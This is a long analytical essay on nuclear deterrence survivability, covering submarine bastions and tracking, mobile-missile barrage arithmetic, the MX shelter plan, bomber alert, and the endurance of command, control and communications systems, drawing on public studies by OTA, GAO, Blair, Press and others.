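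Russian and Chinese submarines have to pass close to American allies to reach the open ocean. Norway watches the route from the Barents Sea into the Atlantic, while Japan and the United States have sensors in the straits between China's coastal seas and the Pacific. Both countries therefore keep most of their missile submarines in bastions, which are sea areas near home that ships, aircraft and attack submarines can defend. Russia mainly uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is thought to use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

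A bastion makes the search area smaller but more dangerous for the searcher. However, the ships and aircraft guarding the bastion cannot do anything else. The United States avoids this problem by making its missile submarines quiet enough to patrol alone.

The gap in noise seems to be narrowing. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and US naval intelligence had earlier expected Russia's Borei-class missile submarines to be only slightly noisier than those. The evidence on China conflicts. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's missile submarines as noisier than older Russian attack submarines, while a Chinese source claimed that they were as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese boats were quiet enough that the Navy could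 not be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

Fanell concluded that American attack submarines should follow every Chinese missile submarine from the moment it leaves port, ready to sink it. This might protect American cities if it worked, but it would also take away China's reason to wait before launching. If the Chinese government believed American submarines were following its missile submarines, it would have to decide early in a crisis whether to fire their missiles.

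An ordinary naval war could have the same effect by accident. Chinese attack submarines and missile submarines use some of the same waters, and an American commander hunting attack submarines might sink a missile submarine. The losses could be slow, in which case the owner would have time to think as its deterrent shrank. In Stefanick's example, there is a 28 percent chance that two months of searching would find only one or two of the five boats.

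India's position is weaker still. It has few boats, and the first one entered service with missiles that could fly only about 750 kilometres, so it would have to get close to an enemy coast to use them. Newer missiles with a range of about 3,500 kilometres let a boat threaten more targets from the Bay of Bengal, but the bay offers less room to hide than a whole ocean would.

### Submarines in port

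Boats in port cannot hide, and an attack without warning could destroy all of them. If eight to ten American boats are at sea, four to six are in port, and Britain and France may each have three of their four boats in port.

Leaving port is also risky, because an enemy waiting outside can follow a submarine without having to search for it at random. Lowther and Williams write in War on the Rocks that the American missile submarine *James Madison* collided in 1974 with a Soviet attack submarine that was waiting outside the US base at Holy Loch in Scotland. The US Navy escorts its missile submarines with armed vessels until they reach a safe place to dive, and navies could use underwater robots to check hulls for tracking devices.

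Lowther and Williams cite these dangers to argue for keeping land-based missiles ready to launch. But they call the boats at sea a "small portion", while public estimates suggest well over half are at sea. If the roughly 1,000 warheads on American submarines are spread evenly across the boats, between about 570 and 710 are at sea and would survive an attack on the ports.

Losing the submarines in port would matter more to a smaller fleet. Blair and colleagues propose an American force of five missile submarines with 640 warheads. Three of them, carrying 384 warheads, would be at sea. A surprise attack on the ports would destroy the other two, or 40 percent of the force.

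A government that expects a crisis can send more submarines to sea, which leaves fewer in port to destroy and gives an attacker more to find. But an opponent might see the sudden departures as preparation for a first strike. Keeping most of the fleet on patrol in peacetime avoids that signal, though it requires more crews and more maintenance.

### What the next American boats cost

The US Navy is replacing its 14 Ohio-class submarines with 12 boats of a new Columbia class, and has called this its top priority since 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025), the Navy bought the first boat in the 2021 budget year and the second in 2024, and wanted to buy the third in 2026. The class will cost more than $100 billion.

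Defense One (2024) reported that the first boat would cost an estimated $8.6 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, expected it to cost more. The GAO calculated that the overrun would likely be more than six times what the shipbuilder estimated and almost five times what the Navy estimated, which could leave the government paying hundreds of millions of dollars extra.

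The first boat is also late. In April 2024 the Navy expected delivery between October 2028 and February 2029, 12 to 16 months behind the original date. It later moved the estimate to March 2029, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy foresees additional delays in the Columbia Class programme*. The program may since have made up some of the delay. In February 2026 the boat was about 65 percent complete, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy to receive first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2028*. In April the president of General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat division is building it, told investors to expect delivery by the end of 2028. That would still be more than a year late, and GAO has warned that a late delivery could prevent the boat from starting patrols in 2030 as planned.

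How many missile submarines the United States needs depends on what it wants retaliation to achieve. Blair and colleagues think five would be enough to destroy an attacker's leadership facilities and economic infrastructure, with conventional and cyber forces covering some of the targets. They estimate seven to ten would cover the targets in the existing war plan, including Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. A country that does not try to destroy an opponent's weapons can therefore buy fewer submarines, although an enemy would then have fewer to find.

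The new missile submarines of the Columbia class and its foreign counterparts should still be in service in the 2080s, and they will have to stay hidden for longer than anyone can forecast with confidence. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain secure for at least 20 years.

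## Mobile missiles, decoy shelters and recallable bombers

Weapons on land or in the air can also survive a first strike if the attacker does not know where they will be when the warheads arrive. Russia and China keep many of their land-based missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that can carry, raise and fire a missile. Von Hippel describes this as their response to the MX and Trident II, American missiles accurate enough to destroy silos.

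### The barrage calculation

A truck carrying a missile is far easier to destroy than a silo. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated in *MX Missile Basing* (1981) that a mobile launcher could probably withstand a blast pressure of 5 to 10 psi, compared with about 2,000 psi for an American silo. The wind behind the blast wave would tip the launcher over. But an attacker who doesn't know where the truck is has to hit every place it could have reached.

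A launcher that moves at speed v for a time t may be anywhere within a radius vt of where the attacker last located it. If each warhead destroys every launcher within a lethal radius r, the number of warheads needed to cover the area is roughly

N = (vt/r)²

The Office of Technology Assessment gives a lethal radius of 4 miles for a one-megaton warhead against a 5-psi vehicle. A launcher travelling at 40 miles per hour can be up to 20 miles away after half an hour, so the attacker needs (20/4)², or 25, warheads to cover that area. After two hours, the attacker needs 400.

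Most modern warheads are smaller. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, by the political scientist Daryl Press (2023), uses a yield of 335 kilotons for a warhead on the American Minuteman III. Lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield, as it does for silos, so this warhead's would be about 2.8 miles.

| Time since the launcher was last located | Distance it could have travelled | Warheads needed, 1 megaton | Warheads needed, 335 kilotons |
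|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 miles | 6 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 20 miles | 25 | 52 |
| 1 hour | 40 miles | 100 | 210 |
| 2 hours | 80 miles | 400 | 830 |
| 6 hours | 240 miles | 3,600 | 7,500 |

Even if all of the roughly 1,500 warheads on American strategic missiles had a yield of 335 kilotons, a barrage with a half-hour delay would take all of them to attack about 30 launchers.

The formula can give too few warheads or too many. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so covering the whole area takes about a fifth more warheads. Destroying a sturdier vehicle also takes more. If it takes 10 psi to destroy the vehicle, the lethal radius of a one-megaton warhead shrinks to about 3 miles, and the number needed rises from 25 to 44. But a launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go, and along a single highway the number of warheads grows in proportion to the time the launcher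 has to move, rather than to the square of that time. The Office of Technology Assessment considered 100 missile convoys on American highways and estimated that the Soviet Union could destroy them with 330 one-megaton warheads if it located each convoy half an hour before impact, or 660 if it located them an hour before. Without tracking, it would need 13,000 to cover the 80,000 miles of suitable four-lane road.

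Better accuracy and splitting each missile's payload into more warheads made silos vulnerable, but neither helps much against a mobile launcher that could be anywhere in a large area. A missile carrying one eight-megaton warhead can barrage about the same area as a similar missile carrying seven 430-kiloton warheads. An attacker who wants to barrage mobile launchers therefore has to build more missiles.

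All this applies only to launchers that have already left their bases. Launchers that wait for an alarm and then drive for half an hour at 50 miles per hour are still within 25 miles of a known point, and 39 one-megaton warheads can cover that area however many launchers the base holds. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a force like this would need hours of warning. A government that keeps its launchers at base is therefore under much the same time pressure as one with silos.

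### Hiding 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

The MX missile was too big for the roads. With its launcher, it would have weighed 500,000 to 600,000 pounds and been about 160 feet long, while no state allowed more than 100,000 pounds on its highways even with a special permit. Driving it across open country would have taken too much land. Even with unusually sturdy vehicles, the force would have needed 96,000 square miles, an area larger than Utah, for half of it to survive 3,000 one-megaton warheads.

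In 1979 the Carter administration chose to hide the missiles instead. It planned to spread 200 of them among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. (Von Hippel gives 5,000 shelters, but 4,600 is the figure in the 1981 study.) Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart. A truck would move the missile and 22 decoys among them, so an attacker would have to attack all 23 shelters to be sure of hitting the missile.

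The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that each Soviet warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying its target. If the missiles had been in 200 ordinary silos, 200 warheads would have destroyed about 170 missiles. With the shelters, the same result would have taken 4,600 warheads. Each MX carried ten warheads, so the attacker would have used about 27 warheads for every ten it destroyed.

The Soviet Union could have responded by building more warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it might have up to 7,000 available for an attack on the shelters by 1990. On the same assumptions, an attack of that size would have left about 17 missiles. For 100 to survive, the United States would have needed 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters by 1990, and 550 missiles in 12,500 shelters by 1995. The estimated cost, including ten years of operation, rose from $43.5 billion for the original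 plan to $62.4 billion and then $82.6 billion, in 1980 dollars. Construction would have taken so long that officials would have had to choose the number of shelters before they knew what the Soviet Union was building. GAO warned Congress that nobody could predict the system's final size or cost.

The plan also depended on secrecy. If Soviet intelligence had found a way to tell missiles from decoys, 200 warheads would again have been enough to target every missile. Engineers would have had to match the decoys to the missiles in dozens of ways, including the amount of metal a detector would register. The Office of Technology Assessment called this the equivalent of a new technology and expected some doubts to remain even after testing.

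People in Nevada and Utah had their own reasons to object. Construction would have taken 25,000 to 40,000 workers, and including families and services, as many as 250,000 people might have moved into thinly populated valleys. Thousands of square miles of grazing land might never have recovered. The shelters would also have been targets for thousands of nuclear warheads. Estimates of fallout deaths from an attack on the shelters alone ranged from under 5 million to over 20 million, depending on the wind.

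In May 1981 the Mormon Church came out against the plan, according to newspaper reports cited in the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. Von Hippel writes that the two states rejected it. Local opposition was probably not enough by itself to stop the plan. Zwart (2012) also lists rivalry between the military services, competition for money, arms control, and a struggle between the Reagan administration and opponents in Congress. After the United States settled for 50 MX missiles in old silos, it planned to add a small mobile missile, nicknamed Midgetman, which would have avoided the weight problem, but it never deployed that missile either.

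### How sensors find a launcher

Better tracking threatens mobile launchers because it shortens the time between the last sighting and the arrival of the warheads. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that cloud cover and American countermeasures would make it risky for the Soviet Union to rely on satellites to track American launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

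Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), and in a summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that technology has since made it much harder for states to hide their weapons. Radar satellites can see through cloud, and drones can watch the same area for hours. Sensors left on the ground can detect a passing vehicle's vibration, noise and sometimes its radioactive cargo. Signals intelligence, the interception of radio and other electronic emissions, can reveal a crew that is talking to its commanders. Faster computers get the data to the attacker's commanders while it is still useful.

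Press adds that continuous observation is more useful than occasional pictures because it reveals how a missile force usually operates. Machine learning can search the resulting large volume of data for launchers, and he writes that this is already happening. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise argues that the United States and other countries are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

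Lieber and Press still call finding mobile forces a major challenge. As with submarines, a disarming strike would need their locations in real time. Even if satellites tracked a launcher perfectly until the attacker fired, it could drive 20 miles during a 30-minute missile flight, and the attacker would need 52 warheads of 335 kilotons each to be confident of destroying it. With a 15-minute flight from a nearby submarine, the attacker would need 13. A missile that received new coordinates in flight could account for the launcher's movement. But Press reports that American nuclear missiles and bombs generally do not depend on outside signals, partly because an enemy could use the link to interfere with the weapon.

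Launchers do not move all the time, however. Crews have to rest and refuel, and they may park under cover to avoid being seen. Destroying a parked launcher at a known location takes only a warhead or two, so the main danger from continuous surveillance is that the attacker could strike while the launchers are parked.

An attacker would have to catch nearly all the mobile launchers at once. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each of 30 launchers, it has about a 4 percent chance of catching them all. At 99 percent each, that chance rises to 74 percent. But the chances may not be independent, because a single new detection method might expose all the launchers together, as it might with submarines.

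### Decoys, tunnels and short trips outside

Decoys are probably the cheapest countermeasure. Each one that sensors cannot tell from a real launcher adds another circle for the attacker to cover. If each of thirty launchers had three such decoys, the attacker would need about 6,200 warheads of 335 kilotons at a half-hour delay, instead of about 1,600.

Analysts disagree about whether artificial intelligence will help more with deception or detection. Press thinks algorithms will get better at recognizing launchers as they train on more data. He also notes that even sceptics expect the operators of nuclear forces to become less confident that their weapons would survive. This loss of confidence could do damage even if the sensors work poorly, because a government that believes its launchers are exposed has the same reason to fire early whether or not it is right.

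Tunnels hide launchers from anything overhead. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that North Korean missile bases almost always have underground facilities for their launchers, mostly in mountain valleys. The tunnels are harder to keep secret. The National Interest's *North Korea's Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* explains that satellites can spot the excavated rock, the power lines, and the roads a launcher would need. An attacker who knows where the exits are can try to block them.

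The Office of Technology Assessment found the same problem when it considered putting the MX missile thousands of feet under a mountain. Finished exits would have been easy to destroy, so crews would have had to bore their way out after the attack, which could take days or even weeks. That delay ruled out the idea for a missile meant to respond promptly. But the force might have lasted a year or more underground without decoys, and accurate warheads would have posed little threat to it. A government willing to retaliate slowly might accept the delay, although nobody had built the equipment or found a sure way to get orders to the crews.

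Crews can also limit their time in the open. If a satellite passes once an hour and a launcher comes out for 15 minutes at a random time to fire, the satellite has a one-in-four chance of passing while the launcher is outside. Shorter trips make the launcher harder to catch, but its survival then depends more on the tunnel where it hides. Keeping launchers inside ordinary garrisons gives up most of the benefit of mobility.

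Russia and China normally keep their mobile missile launchers in garrison in peacetime, according to the blogger pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* In a surprise attack, the attacker would therefore hardly need to track them, and this vulnerability does not depend on any new technology. Tracking would matter once a crisis had sent the launchers into the field. The post is a scenario set in the 2030s, not a forecast based on tests. The blogger suggests that satellite networks and image analysis could by then find most of the dispersed launchers, but accepts that the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

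### How much has to survive

China is the best-known case of a nuclear power that accepted a poor chance of retaliating. According to an older account by the Federation of American Scientists, China was thought to store its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime and would probably disperse its mobile missiles in a crisis.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what China could have fired back after a Soviet first strike in 1984 and after American ones in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in each case. In a talk at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Wu (2019) said this was partly a choice, because Chinese leaders gave political control of the weapons priority over survivability and relied on the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

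They also counted on an attacker doubting that it could destroy every weapon, which Wu calls "first strike uncertainty" in *Certainty of Uncertainty*. If, to use invented numbers, China had 20 missiles and each had a 5 percent chance of surviving, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one survived. An American president would have to weigh the likely loss of a city against whatever a first strike could achieve.

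Press describes a long disagreement about whether a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Optimists think that a small probability of losing a city or two will deter almost anyone. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to hold in a war, against an angry or desperate leader. China relied on a vulnerable arsenal for a long time without being attacked, which is some evidence for the optimists, but not strong evidence, since it may be that nobody had a good enough reason to attack. A small chance of retaliation may also do more to discourage an attacker than to reassure the arsenal's owner, who has to decide during an alarm whether to rely on it.

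According to Press, China has since moved towards the pessimists' standard and is building a force that could retaliate with much more certainty. Wu thought China's economic and technical capacity made it highly unlikely that the United States could push the Chinese deterrent back below its 2010 level. In *Wargame Report*, Prawdzik (2023) describes two exercises from 2022 in which a larger and more varied Chinese arsenal was more likely to survive a war over Taiwan and gave the players on China's side more ways to threaten or carry out limited nuclear strikes. Wargames show how informed people reason about a war, so they are better evidence about the players' choices than about whether the arsenal would survive.

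### Bombers that can turn back

A bomber on the ground is as easy to destroy as a truck, but it can get away much faster. Ten minutes after take-off at 400 miles per hour, it may be 67 miles from its base. Blast damages aircraft in flight more easily than trucks, but even if each warhead had a lethal radius of 8 miles, the attacker would need about 70 to cover the area the bomber could have reached. For a launcher that had driven for ten minutes at 40 miles per hour, the attacker would need about three.

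More importantly, a bomber that takes off on a false alarm can return. The earlier calculation of when to launch on a warning assumed that a mistaken launch would cause a nuclear war. A mistaken take-off mostly uses fuel, wears the aircraft and carries some risk of an accident. If that harm is a hundredth of the value of saving the bombers, and all of them would be lost on the ground, they should take off even when the chance of a real attack is only about 1 percent. Von Hippel therefore suggests keeping bombers ready beside the runway in a crisis and launching them on warning, though he opposes launching missiles that way.

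Engineers could give missiles a limited version of the same safeguard. In test flights, US Minuteman missiles carry explosive charges that can split the booster open if it goes off course. Missiles with nuclear warheads do not carry these charges, because an enemy might learn the code that sets them off. Von Hippel thinks this risk could be made negligible. But a device that works by stopping the engines would help only during the first few minutes of flight.

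Bombers extend the deadline but do not remove it, because they run out of fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment studied a plan to drop MX missiles from large aircraft and fire them in mid-air. If the Soviet Union had destroyed the airfields where the planes could refuel, the president would have had to use the missiles or lose them within five to six hours. That is much better than three minutes, but much less time than a submarine offers.

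The aircraft also depend on warning, so an attack that blinded the satellites and radars could catch the planes on the ground. Keeping the MX planes constantly in the air would have avoided this, but it would have cost $80 billion to $100 billion over the first ten years of operation, about twice as much as the original shelter plan. An opponent might also mistake a mass take-off in a crisis for the start of an attack.

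American bombers are not normally ready to respond like this. Lowther and Williams explained in War on the Rocks in 2023 that the bombers are not on daily nuclear alert, so crews would first have to take the weapons out of storage and load them. The two recommended mobile missiles and dispersed, alert bombers, which would make the force harder to destroy, but the Air Force was planning to put the Sentinel missile in silos.

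### Keeping control of dispersed weapons

Moving weapons in peacetime exposes them to dangers they would not face in a silo. The Office of Technology Assessment imagined each highway convoy as two missile carriers, two security vans and a communications van, with ten to twelve people. It warned of accidents, sabotage, terrorism and interference by the public. Missile trains would have faced similar dangers, and because most lines between cities have a single track, the military would have depended on civilian railway staff to let them through.

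Lowther and Williams answer worries about safety with the American record. None of the 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons caused a nuclear explosion, and by their account four decades had passed since the last one. The lack of explosions is reassuring about the design of the weapons. The four decades without an accident are weaker evidence that dispersal is safe, because the bombers were not on daily alert for about three of them. A return to alert flights or highway patrols would bring back some of the conditions in which weapons can crash, burn or go missing.

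Dispersal also puts usable weapons in the hands of more people, farther from the capital. Wu's account of China suggests that some leaders would rather accept a weaker deterrent than give up central control. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might try to avoid this choice by using uncrewed aircraft, which can stay up for a long time and do not require it to trust a crew. But hackers might take over such an aircraft, or its owner might lose control of it, with no crew on board to turn it around.

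## Command and communications that outlast an attack

A missile submarine can stay at sea for months after a nuclear attack, but an American crew may fire only on an order from the president or a lawful successor. If no such person is alive, or the order cannot reach the crew, the submarine cannot retaliate. A leader who expects this has much the same reason to launch early as one who expects to lose the missiles.

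The command system is also a smaller target than the weapons. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) estimates that even the United States, which has many backups, probably has only a few dozen critical sites for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Destroying the weapons would require hitting hundreds of targets. Press adds that decapitation can help an attacker even if it only delays the response, because other warheads can destroy the victim's missiles in the meantime. Such a delay seriously endangers missiles in silos, but a few extra hours do little to help an attacker find a submarine.

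### What has to work after the attack

Someone with the authority to order retaliation has to survive, and the military has to find that person. If the president dies, authority passes by law to the vice president, the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then cabinet members in a fixed order. Officials would still have to establish who is alive and where. A Congressional Budget Office study, *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), warned that this might take some time.

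Evacuating the president from Washington would help command survive an attack, but the president would have to decide whether to launch quickly in the same few minutes. Blair and colleagues estimate that the president would have about ten minutes to leave the White House safely, and could not easily hold a secure conference while boarding a helicopter. They would have the president evacuate first and decide later. Both evacuation and a fast launch decision require warning, and they worry about quiet Russian submarines that occasionally patrol off the East Coast and could fire nuclear cruise missiles at the capital.

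The survivor then needs to know what happened. Hamre and colleagues considered a network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and mobile ground stations for the warning satellites. How much a leader has to know depends on the plan. Press explains that a simple retaliatory strike against targets chosen in advance has fairly modest requirements. A state that plans to fire a few nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war it is losing needs far more, because it has to follow the battle, know which of its own weapons remain, judge whether its strike worked, and still be able to negotiate.

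The United States has used aircraft as command posts since the early 1960s, because a plane in flight is hard to hit. For almost three decades the Strategic Air Command always had one in the air, code-named Looking Glass, with a general on board. Aircraft can also launch Minuteman missiles by radio if an attack has destroyed the underground launch centres.

Submarines are harder to reach, because seawater absorbs radio waves. A signal's strength falls to about 37 percent over a depth in metres of roughly

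δ = 500/√(σf)

where f is the frequency in hertz and σ is the conductivity of seawater, about 4 siemens per metre. For a short-wave signal at 20 megahertz, δ is about 6 centimetres. For a very-low-frequency (VLF) signal at 20 kilohertz, it is about 1.8 metres. Ten metres down, the VLF signal still has about 0.4 percent of its surface strength, enough for a sensitive receiver, while the short-wave signal has vanished. A submarine can therefore trail a wire antenna near the surface and listen while its hull stays deeper.

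A 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long, so a VLF transmitter needs an enormous antenna. On land, the antenna takes up a large site that an attacker can easily find. As a backup, the US Navy's E-6B aircraft unreel a wire antenna several kilometres long and fly in tight circles so that it hangs almost vertically.

VLF carries little data, but a launch order is short. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, puts it at half the length of a tweet, or about 140 characters. At an assumed 50 bits per second, sending it would take just over 20 seconds.

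Satellites can carry longer messages and reach almost anywhere. Engineers can shield them against radiation and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which can wreck electronics over a wide area, but shielding does not stop a missile aimed at the satellite. Blair and colleagues note that advanced surveillance satellites cost about $1 billion each and can take more than ten years to buy, while the weapons that threaten them are much cheaper. They propose using many cheap satellites instead and keeping replacements that submarines could launch after an attack.

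Finally, the crews have to confirm that the order is genuine and unlock the weapons. The United States put locks on its bombers in 1970, at the Minuteman launch centres in 1977 and on its submarines in 1997. The unlock codes come with the launch order, and according to Blair and colleagues, at least one of about eight high-level command centres has to survive to send them. If each centre had an independent 10 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 57 percent. At 30 percent each, it would be 94 percent. These figures would be far too optimistic if a cyber attack could disable all eight together.

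The locks make an unauthorized launch harder, but they also make retaliation depend on those eight centres. Horowitz and colleagues call this the "always-never dilemma", because a nuclear force should always be able to fire on a valid order and never be able to fire without one. They cite Sagan's view that no organization can fully achieve both. Even the American submarine locks are a compromise, because crews have tools on board that could defeat them.

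### Blair's case that the network would collapse

Blair argued for decades that this chain would break. In *Strategic Command and Control* (Blair, 1985), he criticized strategists for comparing how many weapons would survive an attack while neglecting the network that would direct them. He concluded that the network was too vulnerable for effective retaliation, and that this gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. As war approached, American leaders would then be reluctant to let the enemy strike first, even if their declared policy was to ride out an attack. He therefore thought that the United States leaned towards launching early in practice.

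Some of his evidence came from his own service. In the early 1970s he was a launch officer in Montana, working in a capsule that hung from giant shock absorbers six storeys underground. He expected that Soviet warheads could still destroy it, along with the four backup capsules for the same 50 missiles. He later worked as a support officer for Looking Glass. Its most reliable radios had a short range, nuclear explosions would disrupt the long-range ones, and its three-mile antenna tended to jam as it came out of the plane. New studies of electromagnetic pulse predicted that the pilot would be unable to steer within minutes of exposure.

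Training also favoured launch on warning. Blair and his crewmate practised it until they knew the procedure by heart. War games also included two simulated days of fighting after an attack, but they always assumed that communications would keep working. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that the system pushed presidents towards launching before impact.

Official studies support part of the argument. Hamre and colleagues found that critical functions had depended on too few facilities, that links to the forces were weak and mostly one-way, and that electromagnetic pulse could disable important equipment. A senior Pentagon official had called the command system "perhaps the weakest link in our strategic forces". GAO (1981) reported that the Defense Department could not agree on what command capabilities its strategy required.

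Hamre and colleagues were less pessimistic than Blair. They thought recent improvements had apparently made the system good enough for a prompt, massive response, and that its main weakness was endurance. That weakness also helps to explain the lean towards early launch, since a network that may soon fail is most useful at the start.

Estimates of how small an attack would be enough also differ. *Strategic command and control, redefining the nuclear threat*, Grier's review of Blair's book, puts the number at perhaps as few as 250 Soviet warheads. In 2020 Blair wrote that a few dozen would have been enough. The Soviet Union had thousands, enough for either attack, but the roughly tenfold gap between the estimates suggests that outsiders cannot calculate the result with much confidence. Blair wrote his most detailed study of the subject for the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1980s.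 By his account, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confiscated it and refused a congressional demand to return it. The National Security Archive has been unable to find a copy.

There is strong evidence that insiders doubted the command system, but weaker evidence that a Soviet attack would have prevented retaliation. Soviet leaders could have counted on preventing it only if they expected to silence every command centre, the general aboard Looking Glass and every route to the submarines. Fragile command probably did more to undermine American confidence than to tempt the Soviet Union to attack, but a lack of confidence is enough to make leaders launch early.

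### How long the decision can wait

Blair estimates that submarines could survive for days, weeks or months, while the network used to command them would probably collapse within minutes or hours. A government can wait to respond only while both still work.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the network survives the first explosions, and then has a constant chance per hour of failing for good. Its half-life is the time after which there is an even chance that it has failed. If the half-life is h and a leader waits for a time t, the chance that an order can still go out is

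P = 2^(−t/h)

| Half-life of the command network | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 6 hours | 89% | 50% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 24 hours | 97% | 84% | 50% | 13% |
| 7 days | 99.6% | 98% | 91% | 74% |

The half-lives are invented, and a real network would not fail at a constant rate. Its batteries, fuel and crews might last for days and then give out together. Hamre and colleagues noted, for example, that command aircraft need suitable runways and elaborate support equipment, which might not exist after an attack.

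Even a half-life of six hours would remove the most dangerous deadline. The leader could wait for explosions to confirm the attack, and an hour later would still have an 89 percent chance of getting an order out. The leader could not safely spend three days finding out who attacked, negotiating or choosing a limited response. None of this helps if the network might not survive the first explosions.

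Submarine crews do not have to be ready to fire within minutes. In 2018 Blair and colleagues reported that American boats at their launch stations could fire within 15 minutes of an order, while British boats operated at 24 to 72 hours' readiness. They recommended the British interval for American boats because it would relax the strict demands on speed, depth and constant communication. An order could then reach the boat at any point over several days, so a short break in communications would matter less, although the sender would still have to survive long enough to send the order.

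### Repairing the network

In 1985 Blair proposed repairing the command and communications system in two stages. The first would keep it from collapsing under a Soviet first strike and allow it to support prompt retaliation. The second, a long-term goal, was to delay any retaliation by at least 24 hours. He called this "No Immediate Second Use". A comment under Milan's blog review of the book says it would make American retaliation impossible for a day so that leaders could think.

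An enforced delay would rule out a panicked response, but it would also give the attacker a day to hunt for the remaining command posts. With a network half-life of six hours, the order would have only a 6 percent chance of going out after that day. The proposal therefore makes sense only if the network can last several days, which is presumably why Blair wanted the repairs first.

To make the network last, Hamre and colleagues suggested putting command posts and radios in trucks, some of which would always be moving secretly and at random. The trucks would assist the command aircraft at first and take over as the planes had to land. The trucks and some other improvements would bring the command system's ten-year cost to $15.7 billion, $1.8 billion more than keeping the existing system. By comparison, the United States was expected to spend over $130 billion on its nuclear forces in five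 years.

They also considered buying better radars and more advanced command aircraft, so that a president could redirect forces during an attack. This would have cost more, $16.3 billion in total, and done little for endurance. Such equipment is expensive, so a government buys only a few pieces, and each is complicated to maintain.

Forty years later, Blair thought engineers had at least partly repaired the worst fault in the aircraft by protecting their electronics against power surges. Otherwise he still saw a patchwork of old systems, now also threatened by cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. He wanted to raise annual spending on command, communications and warning from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more. Most of all, he wanted a network on land and at sea that could last as long as the submarines, so that the country would no longer depend on aircraft that might have to land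 within hours.

Modernization has since progressed, mostly through new aircraft. In 2024 the Air Force signed a $13 billion contract, running to 2036, to replace the "Nightwatch" planes that serve as airborne command posts for the president. The Navy ordered a successor to the E-6B to relay messages to submarines. Neither replacement was due to take over by 2026. The new planes will be more reliable, but they will still need fuel, runways and maintenance crews, so they do not by themselves provide the endurance Blair wanted.

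The command systems of poorer nuclear states are probably weaker still. Press expects the danger to appear first in conventional wars, because American campaigns usually begin with attacks on radars, military communications and leaders. An adversary may use the same communications links for its conventional and nuclear forces. Its leaders could therefore mistake a conventional American attack for the start of a disarming strike, and they might respond by giving officers in the field the authority to launch.

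### Giving people the authority in advance

A government can also prepare for decapitation by deciding in advance who may act if its leaders are killed. Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options are thought to include retaliating, holding fire, joining an allied navy, and leaving the choice to the commander.

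Before opening the letter, the captain must be satisfied that the British state no longer functions. The checks reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4. A captain at sea has time to repeat them and does not have to act on the first silence, so a false alarm is far less likely to cause a launch than under a launch-on-warning policy. However, the captain may still not know who attacked, and a prime minister writing in peacetime cannot foresee every case.

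British boats can fire without a code from the government, because the letters would be pointless if the crew needed one after the government no longer existed. The main protection against an unauthorized launch is that several crew members have to cooperate. Britain therefore relies on their discipline, while the United States also uses locks.

During the Cold War, the United States gave senior commanders launch authority in advance, a practice known as pre-delegation. Blair says it lasted from Eisenhower to Reagan, although Kennedy only left Eisenhower's instructions in force. The commanders passed the authority on to generals and admirals further down, including the one aboard Looking Glass. Officers could use it only if they had lost contact with the national leaders or those leaders were incapacitated, and only after confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy.

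Like the British letters, this reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because an attack on Washington would not have prevented retaliation. But an officer who inherited the authority had great freedom. A former deputy commander of the Strategic Air Command told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack.

Pre-delegation also put the codes for a valid launch order in many hands. A crew could check that the codes were correct, but not whether the order came from the president or from someone without authority. One night in October 1973, Blair's crew received an emergency message to prepare their missiles for firing. They did not know that Nixon was asleep and that a small group including Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had ordered a worldwide alert because of the war in the Middle East. The message was not a launch order, but it showed how little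 a crew could know about who was in charge.

The Clinton administration ended pre-delegation around 1993. Blair learned of the change from generals, and William Perry, who was defence secretary for part of that period, confirmed it to him. The codes stayed distributed among the military. Blair expects pre-delegation to be reconsidered in any real emergency, because a president who chose to ride out an attack would almost certainly have to consider who should act if he were killed.

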